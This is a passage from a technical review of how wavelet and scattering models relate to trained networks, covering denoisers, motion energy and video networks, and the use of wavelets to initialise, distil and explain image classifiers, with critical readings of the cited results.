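Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, built a denoiser simple enough to show where such waves can come from. It computes a sparse code $z$ with a learned dictionary $\Phi$, much as Zarka and colleagues did for classification, but adds a matrix $M$ of interactions between dictionary elements:

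$$z\leftarrow\rho\Big(z+\eta\big[\Phi^{\top}(y-\Phi z)-c\,Mz-t\big]\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the ReLU, $\eta$ a step size and $t$ a threshold. The weight $c$ grows with the noise level, and the denoised image is $\Phi z$.

After training on photographs, the dictionary consisted of small oriented stripes like Gabor filters. The matrix $M$ made elements that lie along a common line strengthen each other. For example, if the threshold is 0.8, a faint piece of an edge with strength 0.5 disappears on its own. If two strong neighbours on the same line each add 0.3, the total is 1.1 and the piece survives. A version without $M$ denoised much worse and produced spurious edges in noisy regions.

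The interactions also explain the eigenvectors. A disturbance of one active element spreads to other active elements on the same contour, but inactive elements block it. For three elements in a row, each coupled equally to its neighbours, the eigenvectors are (1, √2, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −√2, 1). These are successively finer waves, like the vibrations of a string. The smoothest has the largest eigenvalue.

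The model's denoising error was comparable to that of a U-Net with the same number of weights. This suggests that wavelet-like filters can produce contour-following bases if their coefficients interact, but a U-Net may compute its bases differently. On faces, the model also needed more than contours. Over 30% of its elements had almost no visible pattern of their own, yet removing their interactions greatly worsened denoising under heavy noise, and changes to distant parts of the face were no longer coordinated.

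Some trained denoisers still use fixed filters. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) describes a network with 0.82 million weights whose first layer is a frozen bank of Gabor filters. A trained 1×1 convolution mixes their outputs.

### Features and eigenvalues in larger denoisers

*Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie and Mallat, 2025) examined the channels of a U-Net trained to denoise ImageNet photographs. In the network's middle block, each image activated only a small subset of the channels. The averages of these channels over all positions contained enough information to generate images similar to the original. These averages are a learned counterpart of those used for texture synthesis. Images with similar averages shared fine details and overall layout, but their object categories only partly matched.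 The network was trained without labels, so little in its training pushed it to discard differences within a category.

*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compares the Jacobians of three large transformer denoisers trained on ImageNet. The models that generated better images had larger leading eigenvalues, although the three models' denoising errors were hard to tell apart. In the theory of shrinkage, every large eigenvalue lets noise through, but the optimal eigenvalues depend on how much the possible clean images differ. A weak model may suppress real variation along with the noise, so the larger eigenvalues of the better models need not conflict with the theory.

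Their training experiments fit this explanation. They added a second denoising task with slightly altered inputs, which let them strengthen or weaken the network's response in selected directions. Strengthening the response in the main directions improved the generated images, as did suppressing it in directions unrelated to the data, and doing both worked best.

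## What do structured representations show about video networks?

Video features have to describe motion as well as shape, and a filter can measure motion much as it measures an edge. *A Spatiotemporal Oriented Energy Network for Dynamic Texture Recognition* (Hadji and Wildes, 2017) built a network entirely from fixed filters that measure motion this way. The network recognised moving textures more accurately than the features of a trained network in five of seven tests. *A polar prediction model for learning to represent visual transformations* (Fiquet and Simoncelli, 2023) predicted the next frame of a video almost as well as a U-Net with 76 times as many weights. Both results concern short, local motion. For action recognition, *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the trained networks it examined relied mainly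 on information contained in single frames.

### Motion as orientation

Stacking the frames of a video gives a block with two dimensions of space and one of time. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, who wanted to explain human vision, pointed out that motion is a slant in this block. For example, one row of pixels might show a bright vertical bar that moves two pixels to the right in every frame:

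| | Pixel 0 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ones in the table form a slanted line. A stationary bar would give a vertical line, and a bar moving left would give a line slanting the other way. A filter can detect the slant if its weights have the same slant. Suppose its weights are 1 at each of the three ones and −½ at the pixels immediately to the left and right of each. Its response to the moving bar is 3. A bar that stays at pixel 2 and a bar that moves left from pixel 4 to pixel 0 each match only in frame 1, so the response to each is 1.

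A filter made by multiplying one pattern in space by one pattern in time cannot tell left from right. Adding two such products is enough, however, because

$$\cos(\xi x)\cos(\omega t)+\sin(\xi x)\sin(\omega t)=\cos(\xi x-\omega t),$$

which is a wave that moves right at speed $\omega/\xi$. A video network that filters space and time in separate steps can therefore still detect direction, provided that it mixes channels afterwards.

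The slanted filter's response also depends on the bar's exact position and brightness. If the bar starts one pixel further right, the response is −1.5 instead of 3, and for a dark bar on a bright ground it is −3. Adelson and Bergen's remedy is to use two filters a quarter of a period apart, square their outputs and add them:

$$E(x,t)=(V\star g_{\cos})^2+(V\star g_{\sin})^2.$$

Here $V$ is the video, and the two filters are $\cos(\xi x-\omega t)$ and $\sin(\xi x-\omega t)$, each multiplied by a bell-shaped function of space and time. Adelson and Bergen call $E$ the motion energy. It is the squared modulus of the response of a complex wavelet in space and time, so it stays constant while uniform stripes move past at a steady speed. They mention that one could then take the square root of $E$, which would give the first step of a scattering transform.

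They then subtract the energy for leftward motion from the energy for rightward motion. The result is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward motion, and zero for a stationary or flickering pattern.

Motion energy grows with contrast, so it does not give the speed directly. Doubling the contrast might raise the energy of a rightward channel from 4 to 16 and that of a stationary channel from 1 to 4. The ratio between them stays at 4, so Adelson and Bergen suggest estimating velocity by comparing channels.

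### A fixed network for moving textures

Hadji and Wildes repeated this kind of measurement over several layers in SOE-Net (spatiotemporal oriented energy network). They fixed every filter in advance, so nothing in the network is learned from data.

Each layer begins by filtering the video with the third derivative of a three-dimensional Gaussian in ten directions. Ten are enough to compute the response in any other direction. Some of them measure patterns within a frame, and others measure motion or flicker. The layer next separates positive from negative responses and squares both. It then divides each energy by the total over all directions:

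$$\hat E_i=\frac{E_i}{\sum_m E_m+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. This makes the features nearly independent of contrast. Finally, the layer blurs the energies over space and time, subsamples them and passes them to the next layer, which applies the same filters again.

Hadji and Wildes use two synthetic textures to explain why a second layer is needed. In one, stripes alternately move right and stop. In the other, stripes move right continuously behind a stationary picket fence with the same pattern. The first layer's responses, averaged over the whole video, show the same amounts of rightward motion and stillness in both. But in the first texture, the map of rightward motion switches on and off over time, which the second layer detects as flicker. In the second, the map consists of stripes that stay in place, which the second layer detects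 as a static pattern. These second-layer responses are the space-time version of the second-order coefficients that detect swelling contrast in a still image.

Without pooling across channels, the number of features would grow tenfold or more with every layer. SOE-Net therefore averages all the maps that come from the same filter direction in the current layer, whichever direction produced them in the previous layer. After five layers, this leaves 3,200 features per scale instead of 3.2 million. On one collection of 350 videos, accuracy was 97.7% with this averaging and 96.8% without it.

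The main test was recognising dynamic textures, which are moving patterns such as water or smoke. For comparison, Hadji and Wildes used C3D, a trained network whose filters also span space and time. Both systems gave each video the label of the most similar other video in the collection. The table shows the percentage of videos each system labelled correctly.

| Collection | Videos | C3D | SOE-Net |
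|---|---|---|---|
| YUVL, 5 classes | 610 | 88.0 | 95.6 |
| YUVL, 6 classes | 509 | 89.8 | 91.7 |
| YUVL, 8 classes | 610 | 85.5 | 91.0 |
| DynTex Alpha | 60 | 100 | 98.3 |
| DynTex Beta | 162 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| DynTex Gamma | 275 | 95.0 | 93.6 |
| DynTex-35 | 350 | 96.3 | 97.7 |

The two systems differ by one video on Alpha and Beta. They differ most clearly on YUVL, whose designers grouped the videos by motion rather than appearance. On the five-class version, SOE-Net labels about 46 more videos correctly.

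Motion accounts for much of SOE-Net's accuracy on the five-class test. A version whose filters work only within frames reached 64.0%, and an ordinary two-dimensional scattering transform reached 68.7%. Depth matters less, since a single SOE-Net layer at one scale reached 91.1%, above C3D.

The comparison shows that learned features are unnecessary for these textures, but it is a weak test of what training can achieve. C3D was trained on other videos, and Hadji and Wildes did not retrain it because the texture collections are too small. They also chose the third derivative partly because it did best on YUVL, though with a single layer and scale, the fourth derivative would still have given 89.8% on the five-class test. Dynamic textures also suit fixed filters particularly well because averages over space and time describe them almost completely, as spatial averages do for many still textures.

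### Scattering on a skeleton

For human actions, researchers often replace the pixels with a skeleton, a list of joint positions in every frame. The joints form a graph with bones as its edges. Pan, Chen and Ortega's *Spatiotemporal graph scattering transform* (2021) extends scattering to such data.

A filter on a graph compares each joint with the joints next to it. Suppose the heights of a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist are 0, 0 and 4, and the filter subtracts the average height of a joint's neighbours from the joint's own height. The results are 0, −2 and 4. If the whole arm rises by 4, the heights become 4, 4 and 8, but the results stay the same. The filter responds to bending but not to movement that all the joints share. Applying a wavelet along time to each result, then taking the modulus and averaging, measures how strongly the wrist waves at a certain rate, regardless of when in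 the clip it waves.

*Spatio-Temporal Graph Complementary Scattering Networks* (2021) adds learning to this design. In each layer, some nodes have fixed, mathematically designed filters and others have trainable ones, whereas the learned scattering network for images fixes all its spatial filters. The trainable nodes can learn filters that are not among the wavelets, so good accuracy from the whole layer would not show that the fixed nodes are sufficient.

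### Predicting the next frame by advancing phases

The phase of wavelet coefficients encodes where an object is. Removing it helps image classifiers ignore position, but a model needs it to predict the next frame. When stripes 8 pixels apart move 2 pixels per frame, the phase of the matching coefficient turns by 90° each frame. If the coefficient was 2 in the previous frame and is $2i$ now, the next value should be −2. Extending a straight line through the two values would give $4i-2$ instead.

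Fiquet and Simoncelli's polar prediction model applies this rule to every coefficient $z_t$:

$$\hat z_{t+1}=\delta_t\,z_t,\qquad \delta_t=\frac{z_t\,\overline{z_{t-1}}}{|z_t|\,|z_{t-1}|}.$$

The factor $\delta_t$ has modulus 1, and its angle is the phase change between the last two frames. The model applies the same change again, keeps the current modulus, and converts the predicted coefficients back into an image, without ever estimating a velocity. Each coefficient has its own $\delta_t$, so the model can predict vertical stripes moving sideways while horizontal ones at the same place move up, as when a reflection slides across a window.

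The rule fails when a single coefficient contains two opposite motions. If one wave turns by 60° per frame and an equally strong one turns by −60°, the coefficient is their sum, which takes the values 2, 1 and −1 over three frames. The phase does not change between the first two frames, so the model predicts 1 for the third instead of −1.

The model learns its filters by minimising the squared error of the predicted frame. Fiquet and Simoncelli first trained it on small, artificially shifted image patches. The filters became pairs of waves a quarter of a period apart, as the mathematics of translation predicts. On rotating patches, they became patterns that repeat around a circle. When the data contained both kinds of movement, the filters were a compromise, because the model must use the same filters for every sequence.

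Training on natural videos again produced pairs of oriented, striped filters offset by a quarter of a period. These filters resemble complex wavelets more closely than those of ordinary image networks do. But the architecture strongly encourages this result, because it groups filters into pairs and allows only phase advance between frames. The resemblance therefore shows that wavelets suit the prediction rule, but it doesn't establish that an unrestricted network would learn them.

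The comparison with such networks used wildlife footage, with 292 clips for training and 33 for testing. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted frames in decibels. Higher is better, and each additional decibel means about 21% less squared error.

| Method | Learned weights | Training clips | Test clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the last frame | 0 | 27.10 | 26.41 |
| Motion compensation | 0 | 28.56 | 27.93 |
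| Fixed wavelets, phase advance | 0 | 29.50 | 28.83 |
| Learned filters, phase advance | 7,744 | 30.16 | 29.11 |
| Learned filters and prediction rule | 15,776 | 30.28 | 29.07 |
| Convolutional network, 20 layers | 666,496 | 31.16 | 29.09 |
| U-Net | 591,041 | 31.52 | 29.26 |

Motion compensation, the method behind standard video compression, searches for the displacement that best matches each block of pixels to the previous frame. Here it also assumes that the block keeps moving the same way.

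The U-Net beats copying by 2.85 decibels, and the fixed wavelets alone beat it by 2.42. Learning the filters adds another 0.28, which leaves the U-Net ahead by 0.15 decibels, or about 3% less squared error. Phase advance thus accounts for most of what these networks gain on unseen clips, although the result does not show that they compute it internally.

The model in the fifth row is a test of whether phase advance is the right rule. It learns how to combine squared sums and differences of neighbouring coefficients from the last two frames, and phase advance is a special case of the rules it can learn. This added flexibility did not improve the test results. Fiquet and Simoncelli developed this version to relate prediction to the brain, since the squared terms resemble the motion-energy measurements of cells in the visual cortex. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing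 along the visual pathway* also reports similarities to the brain's visual processing, in a multilayer convolutional network trained to predict its next input.

Both unrestricted networks fit the training clips much better than the polar model, so they can represent more than phase advance. With only 292 clips, much of what they learned did not generalize to new ones. On DAVIS, a collection of 90 short videos of varied scenes, the polar model predicted the test frames better than either network. With far more training data, the networks might predict better than the polar model.

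All the models also minimised squared error, which favours a blurred average when several futures are possible. The comparison therefore does not measure a network's ability to predict one sharp, plausible future.

### What trained video networks respond to

Kowal and colleagues measured the inner layers of video networks directly, separating static information, which a single frame contains, from dynamic information, which requires several frames. Earlier researchers had judged these networks partly by how accurately they recognise dynamic textures, but Kowal and colleagues argue that accuracy does not reveal what the inner layers represent.

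Their method uses pairs of videos. They process one video in two artistic styles to change its colours and textures but keep its motion, and they shuffle the frames to change the motion but keep the appearance. They then average each channel over positions and correlate its values for the two videos in a pair across many pairs. A channel is static if its values stay similar when the frames are shuffled, and dynamic if they stay similar when the style changes.

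For a whole layer, they convert the correlations into shares:

$$\text{share}_F=\frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}}+e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}}+e^{1}},$$

where $F$ is static or dynamic and $S_F$ is the average correlation over the channels. The last term represents a video paired with itself, for which the correlation is 1. Kowal and colleagues describe the shares as percentages of channels, but they are not counts. If both correlations lie between 0 and 1, each share must lie between about 16% and 42%.

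The next table gives the shares in the last layer of two networks, each trained on three collections. SlowOnly receives eight widely spaced frames, and FastOnly receives 32 closely spaced ones. Kinetics-400 is a general collection of human actions. Something-Something-v2 shows people handling objects, and Diving48 shows competitive dives.

| Training videos | SlowOnly, dynamic | SlowOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static |
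|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 21.4 | 38.4 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| Diving48 | 23.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 27.3 |
| Something-Something-v2 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 31.6 | 21.9 |

For SlowOnly trained on Kinetics, the formula gives average correlations of about 0.95 after shuffling the frames and 0.37 after changing the style, so frame order hardly affects the network's last layer. For FastOnly trained on Something-Something-v2, the correlations are about 0.25 after shuffling and 0.61 after a style change, so frame order matters more than appearance.

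Filters that span several frames do not guarantee that a network uses motion. Most of the networks with three-dimensional filters had about the same dynamic share as C2D, whose filters each cover a single frame. Two video transformers, trained on Kinetics like the others, were also mainly static. The exceptions were FastOnly and the fast branch of SlowFast, a network that processes many frames in one branch and a few in the other. In one configuration, connections from the fast branch raised the slow branch's dynamic share from 21.6% to 24.2%.

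The training videos matter as well. When Kowal and colleagues trained networks on shuffled frames, accuracy fell much further on Something-Something-v2 than on Diving48 or Kinetics. Some classes in Something-Something-v2 differ only in direction, such as moving an object from left to right or from right to left. The result for Diving48 is more surprising, because its designers wanted a collection that networks could not solve from appearance.

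Shuffling a video's frames destroys their order but keeps all the poses. A network might still recognise a dive from the share of frames in which the diver is upside down, which no single frame shows. Good accuracy on shuffled dives is therefore evidence that order matters little, but weaker evidence that one frame would be enough.

The measure of dynamic information has a similar weakness. Changing the style of a video also changes the contrast of its edges, and motion energy depends on contrast, so even a pure motion detector might have a correlation well below 1. Running the same test on SOE-Net would show how high the dynamic share can be in a network built to measure motion. The calculation does not require learned filters, although Kowal and colleagues tested only trained networks, and a later version of the work, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal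 Networks* (2022), describes the method as applying to any hidden representation of a trained video model.

Reliance on static information could explain why C3D did worse than SOE-Net on YUVL, where the classes depend on motion. Kowal and colleagues did not examine C3D, so this remains a guess.

### Long actions and large models

None of these studies tests a structured model on actions that take many seconds or compares one with a large video model trained without labels. SOE-Net's first filters span 13 frames, about half a second at 25 frames per second. Fiquet and Simoncelli predict one frame ahead, and their largest comparison network has fewer than 700,000 weights. Kowal and colleagues include networks that sample several seconds of video but don't compare them with a fixed network.

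Wider filters alone would not make the fixed designs suitable for long actions. Suppose one clip shows a hand lifting a cup and then lowering it, and another shows the same movements in the opposite order. Upward and downward motion produce separate maps. A plain scattering cascade processes each map on its own, so if it averages over the whole clip, its features are nearly the same for both orders. SOE-Net combines maps by averaging them, which does not recover the order either. A classifier can recover the order from averages over shorter windows, but it has to learn how to combine the windows.

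A scattering transform with complex space-time wavelets would also fail to distinguish some changes of speed. Playing a video backwards and rotating every frame by 180 degrees amounts to a half-turn in space and time, which leaves the averages over the whole clip unchanged for the same reason that a bowl and an arch have identical coefficients. The operation turns a vertical bar that moves right and speeds up into one that moves right and slows down.

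The polar model preserves phases and frame order, but it assumes that each phase advances at a constant rate. That assumption fails when a bouncing ball hits the floor. Fiquet and Simoncelli expect that predicting further ahead will require learning more abstract representations.

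## Can a wavelet model stand in for a trained network or explain its decisions?

On simulated images of merging galaxies, a classifier with 638 learned weights and fixed wavelet features came within about four points of a convolutional network with 1.15 million weights, but on aerial photographs of rooftops, fixed scattering features were almost useless for finding solar panels. Researchers also use wavelets to initialize networks before training, to extract a simpler wavelet model from a trained network, and to describe which parts of an image a prediction depends on. All of these uses make part of a system easier to understand, but they leave different amounts of its decisions unexplained.

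### Finding solar panels

Grid operators want to know which roofs have solar panels, and networks can search aerial photographs for the panels. In *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on Google photographs at 20 centimetres per pixel. They then tested it on the French mapping agency IGN's photographs of the same roofs at the same resolution, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the camera, the processing, the weather or the date.

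They compared it with a linear classifier on scattering features. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of panels found with the share of detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Photographs | ResNet-50 | Scattering | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| IGN | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The network found 99% of the panels in the Google photographs but only 32% in the IGN ones. Changing the country made no difference to its score, though the foreign roofs were all near France. Doubling the resolution lowered its score only to 0.89. The scattering model's score hardly changed between providers. Kasmi and colleagues concluded that clean fine-scale features carry over to new photographs but discriminate poorly.

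The scores are weak evidence that scattering features carry over between providers, because a classifier that ignores the image would also have a steady score across them. Random guessing scores 0.47 if about 44% of the photographs show panels. Answering "panel" every time would then score about 0.61, more than scattering achieved on either set. The scattering classifier nearly did this on the Google photographs, where it found 89% of the panels but correctly rejected only 10% of the photographs without one. The figures reported for the IGN photographs are 54% and 31%, which would give a score of about 0.45, not the reported 0.59.

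The comparison also pairs the scattering transform with only a linear classifier, while the ResNet learns dozens of layers. On ImageNet, adding learned layers after the scattering transform more than doubled its accuracy. The solar-panel experiment therefore doesn't show whether such a hybrid network would have performed better on the IGN photographs.

### Measuring galaxy mergers

Wavelets suit galaxies better, because a galaxy's position and orientation in the image are unrelated to its history. In *Beyond classification*, Brown, Exarchakis and colleagues (2026) used solid harmonic wavelets, which oscillate around a centre instead of across parallel stripes. If a wavelet has $\ell$ cycles around its centre, rotating the galaxy by an angle $\gamma$ multiplies the response by $e^{i\ell\gamma}$ and rotates the response map. Taking the modulus and averaging over positions removes both effects.

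The task was to distinguish galaxies that had recently merged from those that had not, in images from a cosmological simulation.

| Model | Learned weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Morlet scattering, linear classifier | 2,900 | 68.9 |
| Solid harmonic scattering, linear classifier | 638 | 74.6 |
| Morlet scattering, convolutional layers | 172,000 | 78.2 |
| Convolutional network | 1,150,000 | 78.8 |

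Building rotation into the features raised the score by almost six points and required fewer weights. The hybrid, which applies learned layers after ordinary scattering, scored the same as the convolutional network to within the variation between training runs.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long ago two galaxies merged and the ratio of their masses. For this they added features that keep some phase information, such as the product of the responses for $\ell=1$ and $\ell=2$ and the complex conjugate of the response for $\ell=3$. Rotating the galaxy by 30° adds 30° and 60° to the phases of the first two responses and subtracts 90° from the phase of the conjugate, so the product's phase stays the same. The phase-doubling statistics for textures cancel the effect of a shift in a similar way.

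The predictor then averages the known values of the most similar training galaxies. Its mean error in the logarithm of the mass ratio was 0.33 (a factor of about 2.1), compared with 0.36 (a factor of about 2.3) for a convolutional network. For the time since the merger, the errors were 0.66 and 0.72 billion years, respectively. The wavelet method's advantage was larger with small training sets and had narrowed at the full 12,868 images.

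The predictions are still rough. The mass ratios range from 1:1 to 1:100, and if they are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, always guessing the middle of the range gives an error of about 0.5. Each galaxy also appears in three images taken from different directions, which count as separate samples. If images of the same galaxy were in both the training and test sets, a method based on similar galaxies could partly succeed by matching those images.

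Brown and colleagues shuffled each feature among the galaxies and measured how much worse the predictions became, to find out which features mattered. The most and least important combinations of $\ell$ differed by only about 5%. Every feature has an exact formula, but no short list of features accounts for the predictions. An astronomer can look up the similar galaxies used to make an estimate, but would need all the features to explain why they count as similar.

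### Training a few numbers per wavelet

*Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) offers a compromise between fixed wavelets and freely learned filters. It keeps the Morlet formula but uses training to adjust four numbers for each filter: the direction of the wave, its frequency, the width of the bump and its aspect ratio. With two scales and eight directions, this makes 64 learned numbers, while an ordinary 3×3 layer can have tens of thousands. A second version keeps the directions evenly spaced and shares parameters among the filters at each scale, which leaves eight learned numbers.

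An aspect ratio of 0.5 makes the bump twice as long along the stripes as across them. Lowering the ratio to 0.25 doubles the length again and roughly halves the range of angles to which the filter responds, so the trained filter is more selective about orientation.

The researchers trained such filters with a linear classifier on 1,188 images from each of three collections. The filters became more selective about orientation on CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, but less selective on photographs of textures. The researchers suspect this is because edges matter more for recognising objects than for recognising textures, though the change in the filters alone doesn't establish that. Filters that started with random parameters moved closer to the standard wavelet bank during training, so the standard bank seems to be a reasonable starting point, even if it isn't the best one.

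The learned filters improved accuracy over fixed scattering when there were few labelled images, and their features were about as stable to deformations as those of the fixed transform. Because the channels still don't mix, each feature before the classifier still measures one pattern, or how the strength of one pattern varies. The linear classifier combines these features, so explaining a decision still requires the classifier's learned weights.

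### Starting a network as a scattering transform

Zhang and colleagues give training much more freedom, but start it from weights that compute a scattering transform exactly. They call an explanation generic if it fits every network of a given design, and specific if it accounts for the weights of one trained network. The description of a network as computing sparse codes is generic, because it holds whatever dictionary the network learns. Zhang and colleagues aim for a specific explanation by keeping the trained weights close to the scattering transform.

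Their network has four to six layers of 5×5 filters. At the start, each filter is a wavelet that acts on a single channel, and every weight that would connect different channels is zero. Training first fits a linear classifier while the filters stay fixed. It then adjusts everything by minimising

$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|,$$

where $\theta$ holds the filter weights, including those between channels, and $\theta_0$ holds their starting values. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the network closer to the scattering transform.

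Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on overfitting for all networks within a distance $R$ of the starting point whose outputs change little when their weights change slightly. With high probability, the error rate of any such network on new images exceeds its training error by at most an amount roughly proportional to $R/\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of training images. The training error here includes images that the network classifies correctly by only a narrow margin. Halving $R$ lowers the bound on this gap about as much as quadrupling $M$.

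This bound holds for any starting weights, even random ones, that are independent of the training images and meet the stability condition. Starting from a scattering transform helps only if there is an accurate classifier nearby, which depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues use the bound to guide design but don't calculate its value for their trained networks.

They tested the method on four image collections: DTD (photographs of 47 kinds of texture), EuroSAT (satellite images of land use), MINC-2500 (materials in everyday scenes) and SuroTex (close-up textures). The table shows accuracy in percent. The networks in the "random start" and "scattering start" columns have the same design, and the figures are for training without a distance penalty. The last column shows the competing architecture from *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, which keeps its wavelets fixed and learns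 channel mixing and thresholding.

| Training images | Fixed scattering | Random start | Scattering start | Fixed-wavelet rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 6 per class | 17.2 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| DTD, all | 35.4 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 8–9 per class | 27.8 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, all | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| MINC-2500, 4 per class | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 15.0 |
| MINC-2500, all | 40.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 69.6 |
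| SuroTex, 1 per class | 34.7 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, all | 94.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.5 |

Starting from scattering helps most when labels are scarce. On EuroSAT, it gains 19 points over a random start with eight or nine images per class, but only about 2.5 points with all the images. The experiments used more labels than the table shows, because the validation set used to decide when to stop training stayed the same size as the training set shrank. For DTD, it had 752 images, compared with about 300 training images in the smallest test.

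On MINC-2500, the rival network is more accurate once training uses at least 1% of the images, and it leads by 12 points when training uses all of them. Zhang and colleagues consider this collection the least texture-like of the four, so averages of wavelet responses describe it least well. The rival can combine all the channels at each layer, while each filter in their network combines only a small group of neighbouring channels. The rival's lead is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that learned mixing contributes more than learned spatial filters. However, the comparison doesn't isolate mixing, because the rival also has eight wavelet directions instead of four and nearly four times as many weights. On DTD, which has only about 3,000 training images, the rival classified almost all the training images correctly but only 21.9% of new ones.

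The distance penalty usually lowered accuracy. With all the training images, setting $\lambda=1$ instead of 0 reduced accuracy from 57.2% to 50.0% on MINC-2500 and from 43.3% to 40.8% on DTD. Most of the gain over a random start therefore comes from the starting weights, and the penalty mainly keeps the filters close to them.

### Are wavelet-like filters enough for an explanation?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether each trained filter's weights still summed to roughly zero, as a wavelet's must. They also fitted the closest Morlet wavelet to each filter, measured the remaining difference, and compared the fitted wavelets' directions, frequencies and widths with those of the original bank. These parameters hardly changed with $\lambda=1$, but without a penalty they changed considerably on three of the four collections.

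After moving equally far from their starting points, the fine-tuned filters were also closer to Morlet wavelets than the randomly initialized filters were. This is almost guaranteed, because a filter that starts as a Morlet wavelet can't end up further from the nearest Morlet wavelet than the distance it has moved, while a random filter starts far from all of them. The small parameter changes under the penalty are better evidence, because they show that the bank as a whole kept its arrangement of scales and directions.

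None of these tests measures what the channels do once they mix. Suppose channel $a$ gives the local strength of vertical stripes and channel $b$ that of horizontal stripes. At the start, a second-layer feature is $|a\star\psi|$, which measures how the vertical stripes vary in strength. Training might turn it into

$$|a\star\psi-b\star\psi|=|(a-b)\star\psi|.$$

The filters $\psi$ and $-\psi$ are both perfect wavelets. But if the two kinds of stripes grow stronger and weaker together, the original feature is positive and the new one is zero. The new feature measures a difference between two patterns, and the original scattering path no longer describes it correctly.

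The penalty limits such changes because it also covers the mixing weights, but a small change in the weights can have a large effect. Under Zhang and colleagues' stability theorem, changing each filtering step by 0.01, when its strength is at most 1, could move the features of a second-order transform with 217 channels by up to 30% of the largest image norm. This is the worst case, and real changes may be much smaller. A direct test would be to set the weights between channels back to zero in the trained network and count how many predictions change. If few did, the original description would still explain most of the network's decisions.

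### Distilling a network into a wavelet

One can also start from a network that someone has already trained and look for a wavelet that summarises what it uses. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021) do this in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*. The trained network stays fixed while an optimiser adjusts the wavelet $\psi$ to minimise a loss of the form

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\underbrace{\text{wavelet penalties}}_{\text{valid and sparse}}+\gamma\underbrace{\sum_i\|a_i\|_1}_{\text{attributions}}.$$

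Here $\hat x_i$ is the image rebuilt from its wavelet coefficients, so the reconstruction term prevents the transform from losing information. The penalties keep the filter a proper wavelet and favour having only a few large coefficients. The vector $a_i$ estimates how much each coefficient contributes to the network's prediction for image $x_i$, and the last term adds up the sizes of these contributions.

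The attribution term favours a wavelet that concentrates the network's evidence in few coefficients. For example, one wavelet might give the contributions (3, 0, 0, 0) and another (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The squares add up to 9 in both cases, but the absolute values add up to 3 and 6, so the first wavelet is penalised less. Without this term, the method would find a wavelet that describes the images efficiently but does not depend on the network.

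Ha and colleagues studied a network trained to estimate the overall density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of that matter. Astronomers can infer real maps from the way gravity bends light. The researchers distilled the network into a wavelet, filtered the maps with it, and built a simple predictor from the peaks in the filtered maps. This predictor was more accurate than the original network. It also fits a method cosmologists understand, since they already count peaks in such maps.

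A wavelet model can be more accurate than the network without explaining it faithfully. A faithful substitute would reproduce the network's errors as well as its correct predictions, so a wavelet model that avoids some of those errors must compute something different, at least on those maps. The experiment shows that distillation can find a useful scientific model, which may matter more to a cosmologist than an exact account of the network. But someone who wants to know why the network made a particular prediction would need to compare the two models map by map.

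### Which scales does a prediction depend on?

A heat map can show which part of a photograph influenced a prediction, but not whether the network responded to fine texture or a broad outline there. Attribution in the wavelet domain distinguishes the two because each wavelet coefficient has a scale as well as a position.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, CartoonX, in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*. It assigns each wavelet coefficient a value between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the coefficient to keep and how much to replace with noise. An optimiser looks for values that keep as little of the image as possible while changing the network's output as little as possible. Converting the kept coefficients back into pixels produces an image of smooth regions and sharp edges, like a simplified drawing.

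To test whether such explanations are faithful, researchers keep the coefficients with the highest scores, randomise the rest and measure how much the network's output changes. CartoonX preserved the output with fewer coefficients than earlier methods needed. Part of this advantage comes from compression. A few wavelet coefficients can describe a patch that takes many pixels, so a wavelet explanation can preserve more of the image with the same number of coefficients, even if it is no better at identifying what the network uses. CartoonX also optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures.

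Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave to Explain Them All*, use gradients instead of masks. Their method measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each wavelet coefficient, and they report that it matched or outperformed existing gradient methods on images, sounds and three-dimensional data. For an orthonormal wavelet basis with inverse transform $x=W^{\top}c$, the chain rule gives

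$$\nabla_c f=W\,\nabla_x f.$$

The plain wavelet gradient is the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient. It contains the same information, sorted by scale, so any weakness of the pixel gradient as an explanation remains.

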